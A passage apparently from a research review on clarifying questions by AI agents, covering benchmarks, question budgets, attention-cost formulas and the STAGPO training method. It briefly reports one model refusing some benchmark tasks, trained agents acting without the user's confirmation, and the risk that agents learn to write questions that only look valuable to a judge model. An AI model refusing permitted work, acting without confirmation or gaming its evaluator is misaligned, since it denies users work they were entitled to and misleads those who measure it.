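|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 0.569 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% | 0.561 |
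| Kimi K3 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 44.4% | 56.9% | 0.391 |

GPT-6 Astra resolved fewer issues than the other three leaders on the first turn but the most by the eighth. The final differences among these four are small, but the change in order shows that how well an agent handles a single request does not predict how well it works with feedback. Claude Fable 5.1 refused some tasks, and these counted as failures.

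These results measure how well agents use information more than how well they ask for it. The user points out the next problem after a failed attempt, so an agent can succeed without asking anything. The scores also do not separate the effect of answers to questions from that of unrequested corrections.

### Asking before the work or during it

Li and colleagues directly compared their usual procedure, in which the agent finishes asking questions before it writes any code, with one in which it can switch freely between asking and coding.

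| Model | Passed, asking first | Passed, asking throughout | Requirement score, asking first | Requirement score, asking throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 26% | 71.8% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 13% | 73.2% | 50.9% |

Both models did much worse when they could ask questions throughout development instead of only at the start. Luna passed 30 tasks only when it asked first and 7 only when it could ask throughout. Li and colleagues suggest that the models mixed up new answers received during development with older assumptions. But a separate question phase also stops the agent from rushing into the code, so it may lead the agent to find out more. The lower requirement scores fit either explanation. The comparison covers only the two weakest of the nine models.

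Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, separated timing from the decision to ask. They took tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection, disabled the ask action, and supplied the missing fact at a fixed point in the run. The table shows the percentage of programming tasks that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash solved in at least one of three attempts. The percentages in the column headings are shares of the number of actions the model normally needs when the request is complete.

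| Missing fact | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to produce | 46 | 86 | 67 | 71 |
| Which data or source to use | 63 | 100 | 79 | 75 |
| A rule or limit to respect | 56 | 81 | 74 | 68 |

In programming, late information still beat no information in all three rows of the table, contrary to the warning in the paper's abstract that information supplied after the midpoint is worse than none. An agent can rewrite a patch when it learns something new, although it wastes some work. On shorter tasks with other tools, learning the goal 10% of the way through raised success from 40% to 78%, while learning it 70% of the way through made no difference. Each row covers only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences between columns mean little.

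Both experiments favor early answers, but an agent that asks before looking at anything can miss gaps. In HiL-Bench, agents found most database gaps only after exploring. The better procedure in SWE-Clar lets the agent read the client's files before and between questions, and only writing code has to wait. A sensible default for a coding agent is therefore to read first, then ask, then write, with the ask action still available in case the work exposes a gap it could not have seen earlier.

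Agents did not choose good times to ask the user by themselves. Across 300 office-work sessions, Gulati and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Whether the simulated author answers too readily

A simulated author replies at once and never loses interest, unlike a real one. *BRQGen* (2026) examined issues in two open-source projects, Home Assistant and the Brave browser. In Brave, authors who replied typically took about 17 hours if maintainers asked within the first ten days or so, and longer if they asked later. In both projects, maintainers had waited much longer to ask on issues whose authors never replied than on issues whose authors did. This is a reason to ask promptly, though maintainers may also take longer to ask about issues that nobody cares much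 about.

The simulated author in Ambig-SWE also has too much information, since it is given the file paths and a discussion among developers. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that it may be more responsive than a person, and they limited it to three exchanges partly for this reason. CLARITI's answers come directly from the complete issue, without imitating a person's reluctance or confusion.

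The choice of issues adds a less obvious advantage, because SWE-bench Verified contains only issues that were well specified to begin with, so the simulated author knows as much as someone who wrote a good report. People who write eleven-word reports may do so because they haven't looked at the error message or decided what should happen instead. Shortening a good report makes the text vague but doesn't reproduce this lack of knowledge.

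In other ways the simulated author is less helpful than a person. It can't rerun the program, take the screenshot that CLARITI asked for, or mention an important fact that was never written down. Simulation can therefore make agents look either better or worse than they are. In customer service, Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

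UserSWE gives a rough estimate of how much an ideal issue author helps in programming. Users opened with a clear description and a correct idea of the cause in only 19% of the sessions that changed code, and they stayed clear and correct for five turns in fewer than 1%. On the 50 single-issue tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced the simulated user, whose clarity and correctness could change between turns, with one who was always clear and correct. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 0.580 to 0.656, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash's from 0.562 to 0.628, and Claude Opus 5's from 0.668 to 0.688, while Kimi K3's fell from 0.470 to 0.428. Both users answered every question, so the experiment does not measure the effect of an author who never replies.

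## What an interruption costs and what a limit on questions does

Human-computer interaction researchers treated the user's attention as scarce long before language-model agents existed. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was moderate, and opened the calendar and drafted an appointment if it was high. The thresholds depended on the value of each outcome, so the program should ask in more cases if an unwanted appointment would be more annoying. Horvitz also found that people took longer to be ready for scheduling help when a message was long, so a useful question could still come too early.

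Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people answer batches of office emails while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with questions about every two minutes. Excluding time spent on the interruptions, participants took about 20.5 minutes per batch, compared with 22.8 when nobody interrupted them. They made no more errors, but they reported more frustration, time pressure and effort, and their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to about 9.3 on a 20-point scale. A reward based only on speed and accuracy would not have captured this harm. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper co-written by Robert Marsh, instead reported that interruptions made tasks take longer and had no effect on stress, so the harm may depend on the kind of work.

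### A budget and a cost for each question

*Ask Less, Ask Better*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Columbia University and Oracle, separates how often an agent asks from how well it asks. It limits frequency with an interruption budget, the maximum number of optional requests the agent may send the user during a task. Requests that the company's policy requires, such as verifying a customer's identity or getting confirmation before changing an order, do not count against the budget, but a message that combines a required request with an optional one does. The agent's prompt states the budget, and once the agent uses it up, software blocks further optional requests and tells the agent to proceed with what it knows.

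The second measure is the user-attention cost. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model acting as judge, gives each question a readability score r from 0 to 20 and a value score v from 0 to 10. A valuable question asks for something that the task requires, that the agent cannot find in the conversation or look up, and that the user can supply. The judge does not see the user's reply, so a sensible question keeps its score even if the answer turns out not to help. The cost of a conversation is the sum over all its optional questions,

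A = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)].

Each question therefore costs between 1 and 3 units. The table shows two questions that a shopping agent might ask, with illustrative scores.

| Question | r | v | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which size do you want? | 16 | 8 | 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| What is the price of this shirt? (The product page lists it.) | 18 | 2 | 1 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.9 |

The question about the price is easier to read but costs more, because the agent could have looked up the answer.

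The formula penalizes each message by the base unit, which gives an agent a reason to combine questions. Agents put more than one question in 53% of their optional messages without a budget and in 64% with a budget of one. The readability score penalizes combined questions, but usually by less than the penalty for a second message.

### What people found tiring

To test the measure, two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations from customer service and shopping. In half the pairs, the two conversations had equal numbers of optional questions but differed in cost by at least 0.5 units. The annotators judged the higher-cost conversation in these pairs more tiring overall in 75% of their answers, excluding ties. The 95% confidence interval is wide (64.5% to 84.9%) but lies entirely above chance.

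In the other half of the pairs, one conversation had more questions. The annotators nearly always (90.8%) said its questions were more burdensome, but they found that conversation more tiring overall in only 62.5% of answers.

For pairs with equal counts, the value score alone predicted overall tiredness 73.6% of the time, and the effort score alone 57.3%. The researchers conclude that questions not worth asking, rather than long ones, make conversations tiring. But the study could hardly have detected an effect of reading effort, because pairs typically differed by only 0.10 units in effort, compared with 0.70 in value. The annotators were also reading other people's conversations with simulated users, not losing time from their own work.

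### What agents lose under a limit

The main experiment tested eight models on retail, airline and phone-support tasks from τ-bench and its successor, and on a shopping task that hides most of the buyer's preferences. GPT-5.5 played the user, who opened with a one-sentence goal and revealed further facts only when the agent asked. The researchers applied the limits only at test time and did not train any of the models to work within them.

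The table gives averages over the eight models and four domains. The rewards for one and two questions, and the costs in units, are calculated from the averages and differences reported in the paper.

| Limit on questions | Reward (0–100) | Attention cost | Cost saved | Share of reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 35.4 | 0 | 100% | 72% | 0% |
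| One | 42.3 | 1.19 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 45.4 | 2.13 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 46.6 | 2.84 | 36% | 94% | 80% |
| No limit | 49.4 | 4.42 | – | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns differ because agents earned most of their reward without asking anything. An agent that could ask no optional questions still scored 35.4, or 72% of the unlimited score of 49.4. Unlimited questions therefore added only 14 points, and an agent limited to one question gained 6.9 of them. That agent kept 86% of the unlimited score but only 49% of the gain from asking. The second percentage better measures how a limit affects the benefit of asking.

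The effect also varied widely between domains. In shopping, one question preserved 93% of the gain, since a single message can ask about size, color and price together. In the other three domains, it preserved only 20–35%. A limit of three raised the attention cost of shopping by 10%. The prompt describing the limit may have encouraged some models to ask, since the limit itself can't have caused the increase.

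Most of the savings come from asking fewer questions rather than better ones. If every optional message counted as one unit, the three limits would save 70%, 49% and 33%, nearly the same as with the surcharges. The exemptions matter much more than the surcharges. Without a limit, agents sent 2.84 optional messages and 3.44 exempt ones per conversation. Counting each exempt request as one unit would reduce the savings to 38%, 27% and 17%.

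### Which models ask well

Dividing the reward gained from asking by the attention cost shows how efficiently each model asks.

| Model | Reward with no questions | Reward with no limit | Points gained per unit, no limit | Points gained per unit, limit of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.5 | 74.4 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Grok-4.6 | 36.3 | 66.0 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.4 | 46.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
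| GPT-5.4 | 40.5 | 53.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.0 | 29.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Grok-4.3 | 42.4 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0 | 48.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 17.7 | 20.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

GPT-6 Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit as any other model when they could ask freely. A limit of three questions hardly affected GPT-6 Astra's reward, which stayed at 74.3, but Grok-4.3's fell from 57.0 to 49.2. Grok-4.3 had the second-highest score without asking but only the sixth-highest efficiency, so being good at the task without help did not guarantee good questions.

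The contrast is sharpest in phone support, where GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 optional questions for a gain of 5.5 points and GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 for a gain of 31.9. But GPT-6 Astra also sent about 12 exempt messages per conversation. These include troubleshooting steps for the user to carry out on the phone, so an agent that asks few questions can still make a lot of work for the user.

### Telling an agent to ask less

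A prompt warning that questions take the user's time and attention reduced the attention cost by only 16%, and reward fell by 2.4 points. A limit of three questions reduced the attention cost by more than twice as much, with a similar drop in reward.

The researchers also adapted Dong and colleagues' value-of-information rule to filter clarifying questions, but the filter increased the cost by 4% and lowered reward by 2.0 points. It estimated how much an answer would raise the probability of the agent's leading interpretation, but not whether this would improve the result. In a sample of its decisions, 82% of the best available questions passed its threshold, and among the questions it approved, its estimates did not correlate with the judge's value scores. Dong and colleagues' own rule uses expected task reward, so this is evidence against reducing uncertainty for its own sake, not against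 their method.

### Reviewing questions against a memory

A budget limits how many questions an agent sends, but the agent still chooses which ones to ask. To guide that choice, the researchers added memory-guided review. When the agent drafts an optional question, a second call to the same model compares it with a memory of the user's replies word for word, a summary of the task so far, and links to the supporting evidence. The reviewer then approves the question, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it because the agent already has the answer or can look it up. The review adds an average of 1.8 model calls and about 8 seconds per conversation.

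At the same budget, review reduced the attention cost by 13% and lowered reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge had scored 4 or below for value, but only 5% of those scored 8 or above. Without memory, it removed good and bad questions about equally. Memory helps partly because agents otherwise repeat questions. In phone support, GPT-6 Astra's rate of repeated questions about the user's phone line was 36% without memory, 18% when the reviewer could read more of the recent conversation, and 1% with the stored replies.

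The evidence that the remaining questions were better depends partly on which model judged them. On a sample of questions, the improvement in value was 3.5 points out of 100 when GPT-5.6 Sol scored them, but only 0.7 points, which could be due to chance, when Grok-4.6 did. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores agreed with those of human annotators more often, but the researchers had also used it to develop the scoring instructions.

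Review also blocked some questions that the agent needed to ask. In shopping, the reviewer often treated the options on a product page as the buyer's preferences, but a page that lists several waist sizes doesn't show which one the buyer wears. As a result, agents obtained 22.6% of the buyer's hidden requirements with review and 28.3% without it. The value score doesn't reflect this problem because it covers only the questions an agent sends, so it should be paired with a measure of recall, as precision is in Ask-F1. Agents without any limit learned just 31.1% of the hidden requirements, so in shopping they asked too little about what mattered.

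The researchers then required the reviewer to justify each question it blocked by citing an earlier answer, naming a tool that could supply the fact, or explaining why no answer would change what the agent did. On three models, this raised the shopping reward from 40.0 to 45.2. In development tests on the shop tasks from τ-bench, the rule appeared to lower reward, so they used it only for shopping.

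### When users volunteer more

The reserved user is an extreme case. If the agent says it still needs the reservation code but doesn't directly ask for it, the user is supposed to reply only "Okay — what do you need from me?" The researchers therefore repeated part of the experiment with the benchmarks' original instructions, which make the user more forthcoming. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results, averaged over the shop, airline and phone-support tasks.

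| Policy | Reserved user: reward | Cost | Forthcoming user: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 78.3 | 3.14 | 88.3 | 1.68 |
| One question | 58.3 | 1.24 | 85.8 | 1.03 |
| One question, with review | 70.0 | 1.11 | 83.3 | 1.00 |

A limit of one question lowered reward by 20 points with the reserved user and by 2.5 points with the forthcoming user. Memory-guided review recovered more than half of the loss with the reserved user but lowered reward by another 2.5 points with the forthcoming one. Each average covers only 60 tasks, each attempted twice, so the small differences are uncertain, but the 20-point drop suggests that a developer should not choose a limit from tests with only one kind of user. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, people gave less information up front than most simulated users did, though that does not show that they are as guarded as the reserved user.

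### The break-even value of attention

Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much the user values attention. Let λ be the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. The user's overall benefit is then

U = R − λA.

Two policies with rewards R₁ and R₂ and costs A₁ and A₂ are equally good when R₁ − λA₁ = R₂ − λA₂, which gives a break-even value of

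λ* = (R₁ − R₂) / (A₁ − A₂).

For no limit versus a limit of three, this is (0.494 − 0.466) / (4.42 − 2.84) ≈ 0.018. A user is better off with the limit if they would give up more than about 1.8 percentage points of reward to avoid one unit of cost. Repeating this calculation for each pair of policies in the earlier table gives the best policy for each range of λ.

| Value of avoiding one unit of attention cost | Best policy on average |
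|---|---|
| Below about 0.018 | No limit |
| 0.018 to 0.033 | Two questions |
| 0.033 to 0.058 | One question |
| Above 0.058 | No questions |

A limit of three questions is almost never best on these averages, because the third question and later ones each add about the same amount per unit.

The break-even value changes with the agent, the task and the user. At λ = 0.03, GPT-6 Astra did best with a limit of three questions, and five of the other models did best with a limit of one. For GPT-6 Astra, the break-even value between no limit and a limit of one question is about 0.11 with the reserved user and 0.04 with the forthcoming one. On research questions, where the agent needed clues from the user to identify the answer, limits of one to eight questions lowered reward by 3.1 points and reduced the interruption cost by only 16%. The average break-even value there is about 0.07, so a user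 would have to value their attention much more highly for a limit to be worthwhile.

### From a limit to a training reward

A developer could use these break-even values to estimate λ. Suppose users try several limits and prefer a limit of two questions to a limit of one or no limit at all. If their agents and tasks resemble the averages above, their λ is between 0.018 and 0.033. The developer could then train an agent with the reward R − 0.025A, which would deduct 0.035 for the question about size and about 0.048 for the question about the price.

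These penalties are smaller than some that researchers have chosen by hand, such as the 0.1 that PPP deducts for a medium-effort question. When limited to one question, agents here gained an average of only 0.082 per question, so with a penalty of 0.1 they would have done better not to ask, unless training taught them to choose better questions.

The developer should keep λ fixed as the agent improves, because λ describes the user's preferences, not the agent's skill. An agent that learns to ask better questions gains more from each one, so it should ask more of them at the same λ. Updating λ to match the new agent's break-even value would raise the penalty just as its questions became more useful. The reward would also share a weakness of any linear penalty under GRPO: λ cancels out when every rollout in a group fails. And an agent trained against the judge might learn to write questions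 that look valuable to the judge but aren't.

Different users need different values of λ, and stating the value in the prompt is not enough without training. Berant and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash the penalty for asking a clarifying question and instructed it to maximize the resulting reward. As the penalty rose from 0 to 20 points, the model asked more often, on 50% of queries instead of 24%. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often, dropping from 34% to 22%. The smaller model they trained with varying penalties responded more strongly than either.

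Training can also start from a limit and find the price automatically. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter coding model to pass as many tests as possible while keeping its average number of questions per problem within a budget d. In the usual form of this method, training adjusts the price w of a question after each batch by

w ← max(0, w + η(Q̄ − d)),

where Q̄ is the average number of questions the agent just asked and η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the agent exceeds the budget and falls while it stays below, so the developer chooses a number of questions instead of searching for the price that produces it. Because the budget applies to the average, the agent can ask nothing about a clear problem and several questions about a vague one, which a fixed limit per task does not allow.

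## When the user's answers are incomplete

The simulated users in earlier sections mostly gave a full answer when the agent asked the right question. Real users may answer half of a two-part question, forget a constraint, or have part of their reply lost on a bad phone line. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, University of Notre Dame, October 2026) tested whether practice with incomplete replies prepares an agent for such users.

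They trained the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 with GRPO on two sets of tasks, one from the online shop in τ²-bench and the other from ToolWOZ, in which the agent books restaurants, hotels and trains. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b simulated the customer in both.

### Hiding sentences from the agent

A developer could weaken the simulated user by telling it to be vague or by using a smaller model, but either change might also alter what the user wants and how it behaves. Bao and colleagues first tried two sizes of user model. Halfway through training, each agent did better with the user model it had trained with, but this pattern had disappeared by the end, so model size gave no stable ranking of users.

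The user replies normally, and a program then hides part of the reply. It splits the reply into sentences and replaces each one with the marker "inaudible" with probability p, the masking rate. For example, a customer might ask to return a water bottle in one sentence, give the order number in the next, and ask for a refund to the original card in a third. If the program masks the second sentence, the agent receives both requests with "inaudible" in place of the order number.

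The simulated user sees its own full replies and does not know what the agent missed. The user's knowledge and goals, the task, and the reward all stay the same. The opening message always arrives complete. In most earlier experiments, the missing fact had never come up in the conversation, but here the user has already stated it and can repeat it.

### Training on complete and masked replies

The table shows the percentage of tasks the 4B agents solved with complete replies and with 40% of sentences masked.

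| Replies in training | τ²-bench, complete | τ²-bench, masked | ToolWOZ, complete | ToolWOZ, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Complete | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| Masked at 0.2 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Masked at 0.4 | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| Mix of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 51.0 | 43.1 | 86.1 | 77.8 |
| Rate rising from 0 to 0.4 | 52.9 | 42.2 | 86.5 | 75.4 |

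Masking the user's replies lowered every agent's score. The agent trained on complete replies lost 12.7 points on τ²-bench and 10.9 on ToolWOZ. The agent trained at a masking rate of 0.4 lost only 7.8 points on τ²-bench, but only because it did worse with complete replies and no better with masked ones.

The gains from masked training are also small compared with chance variation between training runs. When Bao and colleagues trained a 2B agent three times with identical settings, its ToolWOZ scores differed by up to 6.1 points. The gains in the table are at most 3.2 points. The largest gain that stood out from evaluation noise, 5.7 points for a 2B agent trained and tested at a rate of 0.2, is also smaller than the 6.1-point difference.

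Training with masking might still help slightly. On ToolWOZ, all four 4B agents trained this way scored slightly higher on masked replies than the agent trained on complete replies. However, Bao and colleagues trained each agent only once and compared all four with the same agent, so an unlucky training run for that agent could explain the pattern.

Training on complete replies also made the agent more likely to act without seeing the user's confirmation. When masking hid the user's "yes" to a proposed change, the untrained 4B agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward did not penalize this because it depends only on the final database.

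Masked training also made users write more. Even when all replies were complete, users wrote 28.7 sentences per conversation with the agent trained at a masking rate of 0.4, compared with 19.1 with the agent trained on complete replies. The number of user turns did not rise, so a count of turns would not show the extra writing.

Other kinds of imperfect training have worked better. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained agents with ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded users and with tools that sometimes failed. On a noisy version of the τ²-bench shop tasks, their 8B agent solved 36.4%, compared with 31.8% for an agent trained by the same method without noise. They added noise to at most half the rollouts and increased its difficulty only when the agent could handle the current level. On food-delivery tasks, an agent trained with noise in every rollout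 did worse than one trained without any. They did not test noisy users separately from noisy tools, so practice with faulty tools may account for much of the gain.

### Why asking more did not help

Prompting an agent to ask again for missing information did not clearly improve its success on ToolWOZ. Bao and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the customer's reply might be incomplete and that the agent should ask for a repeat before calling a tool. The agent asked five times as often after a masked reply. Success rose by 1.9 points for an untrained agent and fell by 1.2 points for one trained on complete replies, but both changes were within noise.

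To find out what would have helped, they took 150 partial conversations in which masking seemed to have removed something the task needed. They continued each conversation from that point in several ways, four times per way.

| What happens after the masked reply | Gain in reward (points) | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives the original reply | 11.0 | 100% |
| The agent asks the user once to repeat it | 4.5 | 41% |
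| The agent is told which booking details are missing | 1.5 | 14% |
| The agent asks whenever anything is masked | 1.3 | 12% |

Asking the user to repeat a sentence once, at the right point, recovered more than three times as much as asking after every masked sentence. Many masked sentences contain nothing relevant to the task, so asking about all of them probably uses up turns that the agent needs for the booking. The repeated sentence is itself masked 40% of the time, which limits how much a single request can recover.

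The 41% may overstate how much one request recovers when booking details are lost. A later check found that 39 of the 150 conversations had not lost any required booking detail and that six more had partly wrong labels. One request recovered only 25% of the loss in the remaining 105 conversations, compared with 94% in the 39, perhaps because those 39 had lost preferences or search conditions instead.

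On τ²-bench, Bao and colleagues tracked order numbers, addresses and similar details through 5,210 training conversations at a masking rate of 0.4. When masking hid such a detail, the agent asked for it in 76% of cases, and 94% of these gaps closed. Gaps that never closed affected 2.8% of conversations and lowered reward in those conversations by 28.9 points, which accounts for only about 0.8 points (0.028 × 28.9) of the 12.7-point drop.

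The agents may instead have been unable to tell which details were still missing. Bao and colleagues asked the 4B agents which booking details the customer had not yet given. The agents listed 62–65% of the missing details, but also 53–58% of the details they had already received. The much larger gpt-oss-120b listed 75% of the missing details and 2% of those it had received. Some of the labels behind these figures were wrong, and answering a direct question differs from acting in a conversation. Telling the agent what was missing also helped little, so failing to recognize missing details cannot be the whole problem.

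Rewarding better questions did not work either. Bao and colleagues tried two versions of a 0.1 bonus on a trained 4B agent. The first rewarded any attempt to repair a gap, and the second rewarded only attempts that recovered a masked fact. The first changed the comparison between rollouts in only 6.6% of groups and the second in 1.9%, so GRPO had little to learn from. Neither made the agent repair gaps or succeed more often on 100 new tasks. More than a third of the first kind of bonus went to routine questions at the start of a conversation.

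They also had a 2B agent write down what it knew and what was missing, and rewarded it for accuracy. Within a group, the accuracy of what it wrote was almost unrelated to success (correlation between −0.07 and +0.04), so rewarding it mostly added noise, and task reward during training fell by 6.6 points.

### Using the written state to compare turns

Their next method, State-Grouped Policy Optimization (STAGPO), keeps the written state but does not reward its accuracy. To solve the credit assignment problem, it uses the state to decide which turns to compare.

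Before each action, the agent writes three things that the user cannot see:

- the need, which includes the goal, the next task and the details known so far;
- the gap, which is the information still missing from the user;
- the fill, which is the agent's last three tool calls and their results.

A program then reduces this state to a short key. On ToolWOZ, the key contains the kind of booking, the next action, which details are known, and whether the last tool call succeeded. It leaves out the values of those details, so a rollout that books for Friday can share a key with one that books for Saturday. It also leaves out the written description of what is missing, because the known details already imply it.

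*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced an earlier method that compares steps starting from identical environment states. Free-text conversations almost never repeat exactly, so STAGPO matches steps more loosely, using the agent's notes. The notes don't have to be correct, as long as the agent describes similar situations in the same way.

Turns from the same task with the same key form a group if they come from at least three of the eight rollouts. For turn t of a rollout that ends at turn T with reward R, STAGPO computes

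G_t = 0.95^(T − t) · R,

which makes a success worth less the longer it takes to reach. It then computes a step advantage and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

A_step = (G_t − mean(G)) / σ,

A_t = A_rollout + A_step.

The mean covers only the turns with the same key, while σ is the standard deviation of all eight rollouts' rewards. STAGPO limits A_step to between −3 and +3. Turns in no group keep the ordinary advantage.

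Suppose an agent attempts a restaurant booking eight times and succeeds four times. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so the standard deviation σ is 0.5 and the ordinary advantage is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Four of the eight rollouts reach the same situation, where a search has found restaurants but the agent does not know the day.

| What the agent does next | What follows | G | A_step | Total advantage |
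|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day | Books correctly 2 turns later | 0.90 | +0.99 | +1.99 |
| Asks for the day | Repeats a search, then books correctly 6 turns later | 0.74 | +0.65 | +1.65 |
| Asks for the day | Books the wrong restaurant | 0 | −0.82 | −1.82 |
| Books without the day | The booking fails and the agent runs out of turns | 0 | −0.82 | −1.82 |

Under STAGPO, the three turns that ask for the day have an average advantage of +0.61, compared with +0.33 under ordinary GRPO. The advantage of the turn that books without knowing the day falls from −1 to −1.82. The third agent's good question still gets a negative advantage because STAGPO scores each turn by the final result.

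The step advantage helps mainly because it compares rollouts that reached the same situation. Suppose the other four rollouts already had the day. Ordinary GRPO compares the agent that has to ask with those four, even though their task was easier, while the step advantage compares it only with others that also lacked the day. If every rollout that reaches a situation fails, the step advantage there is zero.

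A short key can still group situations that differ in important ways. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) warns that repeated states may hide differences in earlier progress. In STAGPO, an agent with two turns left could share a key with one that has ten, though their chances of finishing differ greatly.

### How much STAGPO gained

Bao and colleagues first had each model imitate 33 of its own successful conversations, then trained it with STAGPO. The table compares methods trained and tested at a masking rate of 0.4. InfoPO, from Kong and colleagues, rewards informative turns, and UserRL uses Qian and colleagues' way of assigning credit.

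| Method | Imitation first? | ToolWOZ, 2B | ToolWOZ, 4B | τ²-bench, 2B | τ²-bench, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | 72.0 | 74.8 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 62.5 | 77.2 | 39.6 | 37.5 |
| InfoPO | No | 74.0 | 77.9 | 30.2 | 40.7 |
| UserRL | Yes | 57.9 | 59.1 | 28.1 | 40.1 |
| STAGPO | No | 67.1 | – | 35.4 | – |
| STAGPO | Yes | 76.8 | 81.5 | 40.6 | 42.7 |

The best evidence for STAGPO comes from the 2B model on ToolWOZ. Three STAGPO training runs scored between 75.7% and 77.4%, while three runs of GRPO without imitation scored between 69.1% and 75.2%. The ranges do not overlap, but they are only half a point apart. InfoPO scored 2.8 points below STAGPO in a single run.

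A further test separated the effect of writing the state from the effect of using it to compare turns. In this test, 2B agents started from the same imitation stage and wrote the same kind of state but trained with ordinary GRPO, and they averaged 60.1% over three runs. STAGPO scored 16.7 points higher, well beyond the noise, so the improvement came from comparing turns rather than from writing the state alone.

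STAGPO also depends on the imitation stage. Without it, the 2B model scored 4.9 points below GRPO on ToolWOZ. During training without imitation, the share of turns that belonged to a comparison group fell from 24% to 19%, so fewer turns received any step advantage. With imitation, the share rose from 30% to 48%.

STAGPO's largest lead over GRPO in the table is 16.6 points, for the 2B model on τ²-bench, but GRPO was trained without imitation in that comparison. With imitation, GRPO came within one point of STAGPO. For the 4B model on τ²-bench, STAGPO was 1.0 point ahead of an agent trained on a mix of masking rates, which is within noise. STAGPO's 3.5-point lead over GRPO for that model is hard to interpret because the two scores come from different sets of test tasks (24 and 34) and STAGPO's reward gave partial credit for correct database changes.

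Imitation also explains much of the 4B model's improvement on ToolWOZ. When replies were masked, an agent trained first by imitation and then with GRPO on complete replies solved 80.6% of the tasks. STAGPO solved 80.8% after training on complete replies and 81.5% after training at a masking rate of 0.4. Each result comes from a single run, and the differences are too small to show that either masking or STAGPO helped this model.

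Training with masked replies may have helped the 2B model when STAGPO assigned the credit. Two runs trained on complete replies scored 73.6% and 72.2% when tested with masked replies, below all three runs trained with masking. The agents trained with masking also did well when tested with complete replies, averaging 84.1%.

On ToolWOZ, the 2B agent trained with STAGPO asked more questions than agents trained with GRPO or UserRL from the same starting point, but it needed fewer user replies per conversation (5.9, compared with 7.3 to 10.3). It also ran out of turns less often, in 39% of conversations compared with 47–55%.

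### What masking leaves out

Masking is a fair model of a poor phone line or faulty speech recognition. It also imitates a user who believes they have been clear. Researchers can compare exactly what the user said with what the agent received.

The marker is a less realistic model of someone who leaves a fact out, because it shows the agent where something is missing. A customer who answers only half a question leaves no such sign. An agent could learn to react to the marker without learning to notice an omission. The simulated user also stays cooperative. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) tested agents with simulated users who were impatient or wandered off the subject, and found that agents did much worse even though these users still supplied every necessary fact.

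Masked replies are never wrong. A wrong answer could mislead STAGPO as well as the agent, because the key records only that the day is known, not which day it is. STAGPO would group a rollout that has the wrong day with one that has the right day, and could penalize a sensible booking for the user's mistake.

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these problems together. Its simulated users can start from a false belief, change their minds without saying so, and lose patience. Each question uses up some patience and each rejected solution uses more. When it runs out, the agent has to act on what it knows. On shop tasks from τ²-bench, an agent that could not ask succeeded 49.9% of the time, and one that was simply told to ask succeeded 67.6%. On web-shopping tasks, asking raised success only from 52.5% to 54.8%. Even the best methods drew out less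 than half of what the user had left unsaid.

Such misunderstandings also occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions from a deployed agent platform. Among the sessions on which two automated judges agreed, 23.7% had some mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted.

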